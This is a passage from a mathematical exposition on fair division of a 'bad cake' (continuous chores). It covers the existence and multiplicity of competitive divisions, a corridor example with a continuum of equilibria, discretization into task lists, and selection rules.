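4. Since K is convex, there is a plane through u with all of K on one side. The region from step 3 is on the same side and touches the plane at u. Its surface is smooth, so the plane must be the tangent plane, which consists of the profiles v with v₁/u₁ + … + vₙ/uₙ = n. Every achievable profile v therefore satisfies

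v₁/u₁ + v₂/u₂ + … + vₙ/uₙ ≥ n.

5. Since u is in K, some achievable profile v has no cost larger than the corresponding cost in u. Each ratio vᵢ/uᵢ is then at most 1, but they add up to at least n, so all of them equal 1. Some division X₁, …, Xₙ therefore has exactly the costs u.
6. By step 4, this division has the smallest possible sum of the terms cᵢ(Xᵢ)/uᵢ. A crumb at the point x adds fᵢ(x)/uᵢ per unit of length to the sum if person i does it. So each crumb must belong to someone for whom this ratio is smallest, apart from crumbs that make no difference to the sum.

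If the pay density is p(x) = min over all i of fᵢ(x)/uᵢ, person i earns cᵢ(Xᵢ)/uᵢ = 1 from her share. All her paid work gives her disutility uᵢ per unit of pay, and no other work would give her less per unit. The division is therefore competitive.

A competitive division of a bad cake is envy-free and efficient for the same reasons as with a list. The proofs use the fact that person i's disutility from any piece Z is at least uᵢ × P(Z), where P(Z) is the total pay for Z.

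By the same inequality, every competitive division satisfies the condition in step 4, so the competitive profiles of a bad cake are again the efficient critical points of the product. The division the proof finds has the largest product of all efficient divisions, because no efficient profile lies in the interior of K. If people have unequal duties and person i must earn θᵢ, the proof still works with uᵢ raised to the power θᵢ in the product.

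If somebody's cost measure has no density with respect to length, the sum of all the cost measures can replace length, because every cost measure has a density relative to that sum. If somebody doesn't mind a part at all, the pay for that part is zero. Suppose Ann doesn't mind the near half of a corridor and has a density of 2 on the far half, while Bob's density is 1 everywhere. The only competitive division gives Ann the near half, without pay, and half of the far half. She bears a cost of 1/2 and Bob bears 1/4, because taking the near half doesn't reduce her share of the far half.

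### Why there can be several

With two people, the problem reduces to finding one number, the ratio r = u_Ann/u_Bob. In a competitive division, Ann does the parts where her density is less than r times Bob's, and Bob does the parts where it is more. Let A(r) and B(r) be their resulting disutilities. The division is competitive if A(r)/B(r) = r. They can split the parts where Ann's density is exactly r times Bob's in any way that produces this equality.

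As r rises, Ann takes on more work and Bob does less, so A(r)/B(r) rises too and can equal r at several values of r. On the two-flavoured floor, Ann's density is 1/3 of Bob's on the vanilla and 3 times Bob's on the chocolate. If r is between 1/3 and 3, she scrubs the vanilla and A(r)/B(r) is 1, which equals r only at r = 1. At r = 1/3 they can split the vanilla to make the ratio of their costs 1/3, and at r = 3 they can split the chocolate to make it 3. The floor therefore has three competitive divisions, at r = 1/3, 1 and 3.

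For a good cake, Ann gets the parts where her density is more than r times Bob's. As r rises, her share shrinks, so the ratio of her value to Bob's falls. That ratio can therefore equal r for at most one value of r, so the values are unique.

### A corridor with a continuum of answers

For some bad cakes, A(r)/B(r) equals r over a whole range. Suppose Ann and Bob have to sweep a corridor, drawn as the interval from 0 to 1. Bob finds every part equally tiresome, with a density of 1. Ann's density never falls towards the far end, so in any efficient division she can sweep from 0 to some point x, and Bob sweeps the rest at a cost of 1 − x. If G(x) is the cost of Ann's part to her and g(x) her density at x, the division is competitive when

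G(x)/(1 − x) = g(x).

Since g is the rate at which G grows, this holds throughout a range if G(x) is a constant divided by 1 − x. The following density has that property between 1/2 and 3/4:

- 1/2 from 0 to 1/2
- 1/(8(1 − x)²) from 1/2 to 3/4
- 2 from 3/4 to 1

The density has no jumps, and Ann's burdens from the three stretches are 1/4, 1/4 and 1/2, which add up to 1. For any x from 1/2 to 3/4, Ann bears 1/(8(1 − x)) and Bob bears 1 − x. The table lists some of these divisions and the pay density in the half that Ann always sweeps and in the quarter that Bob always sweeps.

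| Ann sweeps from 0 to | Ann's cost | Bob's cost | Product | Pay density, 0 to 1/2 | Pay density, 3/4 to 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1/2 | 1/4 | 1/2 | 1/8 | 2 | 2 |
| 5/8 | 1/3 | 3/8 | 1/8 | 3/2 | 8/3 |
| 2/3 | 3/8 | 1/3 | 1/8 | 4/3 | 3 |
| 3/4 | 1/2 | 1/4 | 1/8 | 1 | 4 |

In the third line, for instance, Ann's density near the start is 1/2 and she bears 3/8, so the pay density there is (1/2)/(3/8) = 4/3, while Bob would charge 1/(1/3) = 3 for the same work. At the far end, Ann would charge 2/(3/8) = 16/3, and Bob does the work for 3.

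The product is 1/8 for every x in the range, so choosing the division with the largest product doesn't single one out. The competitive rule doesn't narrow the choice either. With two people, a division is envy-free if nobody bears more than half. The efficient divisions of the corridor meet this condition exactly when x is between 1/2 and 3/4, and all of those are competitive. Ann's burden in the worst of them for her is twice her burden in the best.

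If the corridor were a good cake with the same measures as values, Bob would take the near end and Ann the far end, and the only competitive cut would be the one that maximizes the Nash product, x × (1 − 1/(8(1 − x))). The maximum is where (1 − x)² = 1/8, so the cut is at about 0.646 and each person gets a value of about 0.646.

Very small changes to the problem can remove the tie. Suppose Ann must earn 0.99 while Bob must earn 1. In the only competitive division, she sweeps slightly less than half of the corridor, a burden of about 0.249. If she must earn 1.01 instead, she sweeps slightly more than three quarters in the only competitive division, a burden of about 0.502, so a 2% increase in what she must earn roughly doubles her burden.

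An exact tie like this is unlikely in practice, but the corridor also shows that the number of people doesn't limit the number of isolated competitive divisions. We can add a small ripple to the product by changing Ann's density slightly between 1/2 and 3/4, and every peak and trough of the ripple then gives a competitive division. The ripple can have as many peaks and troughs as we like, provided it is shallow enough that Ann's density still rises along the corridor. Two people dividing a list of m tasks, by contrast, never have more than 2m − 1 competitive profiles.

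### Chopping the cake into tasks

People with a bad cake can cut it into short stretches and treat each as a task, as if everyone's density were constant on it. If all densities lie between two positive numbers a and b, then as the stretches get shorter, the competitive profiles of the resulting lists of tasks have at least one limit, and every limit is a competitive profile of the cake.

The proof must show that nobody's cost shrinks to zero as the lists get finer. In any competitive division of a list, the longest share has length at least 1/n, so the person who gets it bears a cost of at least a/n. She envies nobody, so every other share must also cost her at least a/n and is therefore at least a/(nb) long. Everyone thus bears at least a²/(nb), however fine the list. Every achievable profile of the cake is a limit of achievable profiles of the lists, so the inequality in step 4 also holds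 in the limit. For such densities, the 2017 theorem about lists therefore gives a second proof that a competitive division exists.

Without a positive lower bound on the densities, a competitive division of the list can be far from any competitive division of the cake. Suppose again that Ann doesn't mind the near half of the corridor, and somebody chops it at 0.51 instead of 0.5. One competitive division of the resulting two tasks gives Ann the first at a cost of 0.02 and Bob the second at a cost of 0.49. As the chop approaches 0.5, Ann's cost in this division goes to zero, whereas her cost in the only competitive division of the cake is 1/2.

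For the corridor with a continuum of competitive profiles, every list of tasks has only finitely many, and how people divide the corridor into tasks affects which profile they choose. Suppose they treat the near half as one task and the far quarter as another, and divide the stretch between them into ten short tasks. This list has 21 competitive profiles. In 11 of them, the boundary between Ann's and Bob's work falls between two tasks, and the product is 1/8. In the other ten, they halve one of the short tasks, and the product is slightly larger. It is largest when they halve the task for which moving the boundary from one end to the other changes Ann's total burden by the largest proportion.

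| The ten tasks are equal in | Largest product: Ann, Bob | Median profile: Ann, Bob |
|---|---|---|
| length | 0.477, 0.263 | 0.333, 0.375 |
| cost to Ann | 0.263, 0.477 | 0.375, 0.333 |

The division with the largest product is nearly the worst for Ann when the tasks are equally long, and nearly the best for her when she dislikes them equally. Making the tasks shorter does not remove this difference, because it moves the two choices towards opposite ends of the range. The median profile depends less on how the cake is cut into tasks, but it also moves from one side of the equal division to the other. Whoever writes the list of tasks can therefore influence the result without misreporting anybody's tastes.

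Long lists do not always cause this trouble. Gavrilovich and colleagues consider two people dividing many tasks. Each person's cost for each task is a random number between 0 and 1, rescaled so that her costs add up to 1. The paper shows that as the list grows, the probability that all competitive profiles lie close to (1/3, 1/3) approaches 1.

In the limit, the cake is a square. The point (s, t) represents the tasks for which Ann drew s and Bob drew t, and the densities are 2s for Ann and 2t for Bob. When r is at most 1, Ann does the points where s < rt. She bears r²/3 and Bob bears 1 − 2r/3, so the ratio of their costs is r²/(3 − 2r). This equals r at r = 1 and is less than r when r is below 1. By symmetry, no r above 1 works either. The only competitive division gives each point to the person who minds it less, and both bear 1/3. When tastes vary as much as random draws, there is essentially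 one competitive division, so having many small tasks does not by itself produce many.

### What queries can find

As with a good cake, a procedure with finitely many queries can't guarantee efficiency, so it can't guarantee an exactly competitive division either. On a bad cake, the total burden can be any number of times larger than necessary. Suppose Ann and Bob answer every query as if all parts were equally tiresome, so that their burdens in the division add up to 1. Between any two neighbouring points that the procedure has marked, nearly all of the burden for Ann may still lie in the left half, and nearly all of the burden for Bob in the right half. Both would then have borne almost nothing if Ann had done the right half of every gap and Bob the left.

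Nobody can get more than the whole of a good cake, so a procedure that gives everyone a fair share gives each of the n people at least 1/n of the most she could get.

Queries are much more useful if people know roughly how fast their densities change. Suppose the group can cut the cake into stretches on which nobody's highest density is more than 1 + ε times her lowest. If each person evaluates each stretch once, the stretches can be treated as a list of tasks. When the group divides this list competitively and splits any shared task by length, the true cost of each piece of a stretch to each person is within a factor of 1 + ε of the assumed cost. Nobody's share then costs her more than (1 + ε)² times what another share would cost her, and no other division can reduce everyone's cost by more than that factor.

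In the corridor, Ann's density grows by a factor of 4 between 1/2 and 3/4. With ε = 0.01, covering this growth takes 140 stretches, and the two ends bring the total to 142. With two people the table of costs has two rows, so the algorithm by Kroer and colleagues applies, and it needs on the order of 40,000 operations. The result depends on the order of the people. If Ann comes first, the algorithm sets the pay in proportion to her costs, and she sweeps up to 3/4 and bears a cost of 1/2. If Bob comes first, he sweeps from the far end back to 1/2 and bears a cost of 1/2.

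For larger groups, a fine list can be long, and then only the approximate methods for lists are practical. The method in *Polynomial Time Algorithms to Find an Approximate Competitive Equilibrium for Chores* (2021) also works for lists that mix goods and bads, and for people who must earn different sums.

A nearly competitive division, however, may be far from any competitive one. When Ann must earn 0.99 and Bob 1, the division at 3/4 satisfies all the conditions if we allow an error of about 1% in what people earn. Ann's disutility is 1/2 in this division, but 0.249 in the only exactly competitive one. The approximate division is still very nearly envy-free and efficient, which may be all the group wants.

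If people can write down their densities in full, the unknowns are again only n numbers, βᵢ = 1/uᵢ. Gao and Kroer find the prices of a good cake by minimising a convex function of these numbers. For a bad cake, the corresponding function has a minimum in place of the maximum:

∫ minᵢ βᵢ fᵢ(x) dx − Σᵢ log βᵢ.

Where this function is smooth, the competitive divisions are its stationary points. It is not convex, so there may be many of them. At a competitive division, its value is n plus the logarithm of the product of the costs. For the corridor, the function has a valley with a level floor between the two extreme divisions, so a search that moves downhill can stop anywhere along that floor.

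With two people, there is a more reliable way to find every competitive division. One can arrange the crumbs of the cake by the ratio of Ann's density to Bob's, let r run from the lowest ratio to the highest, and record every value of r where A(r)/B(r) equals r. A graph of A(r)/B(r) and r shows all these divisions, including any continuous range.

### Which selection rules remain

The largest product may not single out one division of a bad cake. When two people divide a list of bads, they can almost always choose the median competitive profile instead. Gavrilovich and colleagues show that almost every list of bads has an odd number of competitive profiles, whatever the size of the group. Their argument treats the achievable profiles as a ball and the direction in which the product grows as hair on it. Combing the hair flat leaves an even number of cowlicks, which are the competitive profiles.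 Exactly one of them belongs to the problem in which the same items are goods, so an odd number remain for the bads. A continuous range of competitive profiles, however, has no median by counting, and its midpoint depends on whose cost is used as the scale. For the corridor, the midpoint by Ann's cost gives her a cost of 3/8 and Bob 1/3, while the midpoint by Bob's cost gives her 1/3 and him 3/8.

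Two people can still divide exemptions instead of work. In the corridor, Ann then sweeps up to the point 0.646, and each person bears a burden of about 0.354. This is also one of the competitive divisions of the bad cake, but dividing exemptions does not always produce one.

The egalitarian rule works for any number of people. It starts with everyone bearing 0 and raises everyone's burden equally until the profile enters the set K. Since K is closed, there is a first such profile, so the rule always has an answer. If everyone minds every part of the cake, the division is efficient and everyone bears the same fraction of the whole burden by her own measure. For the corridor it gives 0.354 each, the same as dividing exemptions. As with a list, it can leave somebody envious. With four or more people, no single-valued rule for bad cakes is efficient, envy-free and continuous, because every list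 of tasks is a bad cake and the 2017 result rules out such a rule for lists.

A group that values envy-freeness more than continuity can choose among the competitive divisions by a further criterion, such as minimising the largest individual cost. For the corridor this again gives the equal division, and for the two-flavoured floor it gives the division by flavour. The proof above guarantees that a competitive division exists, but the group has to find all of them before choosing, which is realistic for two people or a short list.

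Tossing a coin between the extremes is simpler and leaves nobody envious, whichever way the coin falls, but it wastes effort. If Ann and Bob toss a coin to decide whether she sweeps up to 1/2 or up to 3/4, each bears 3/8 (0.375) on average, and both would do better with the certain 0.354.
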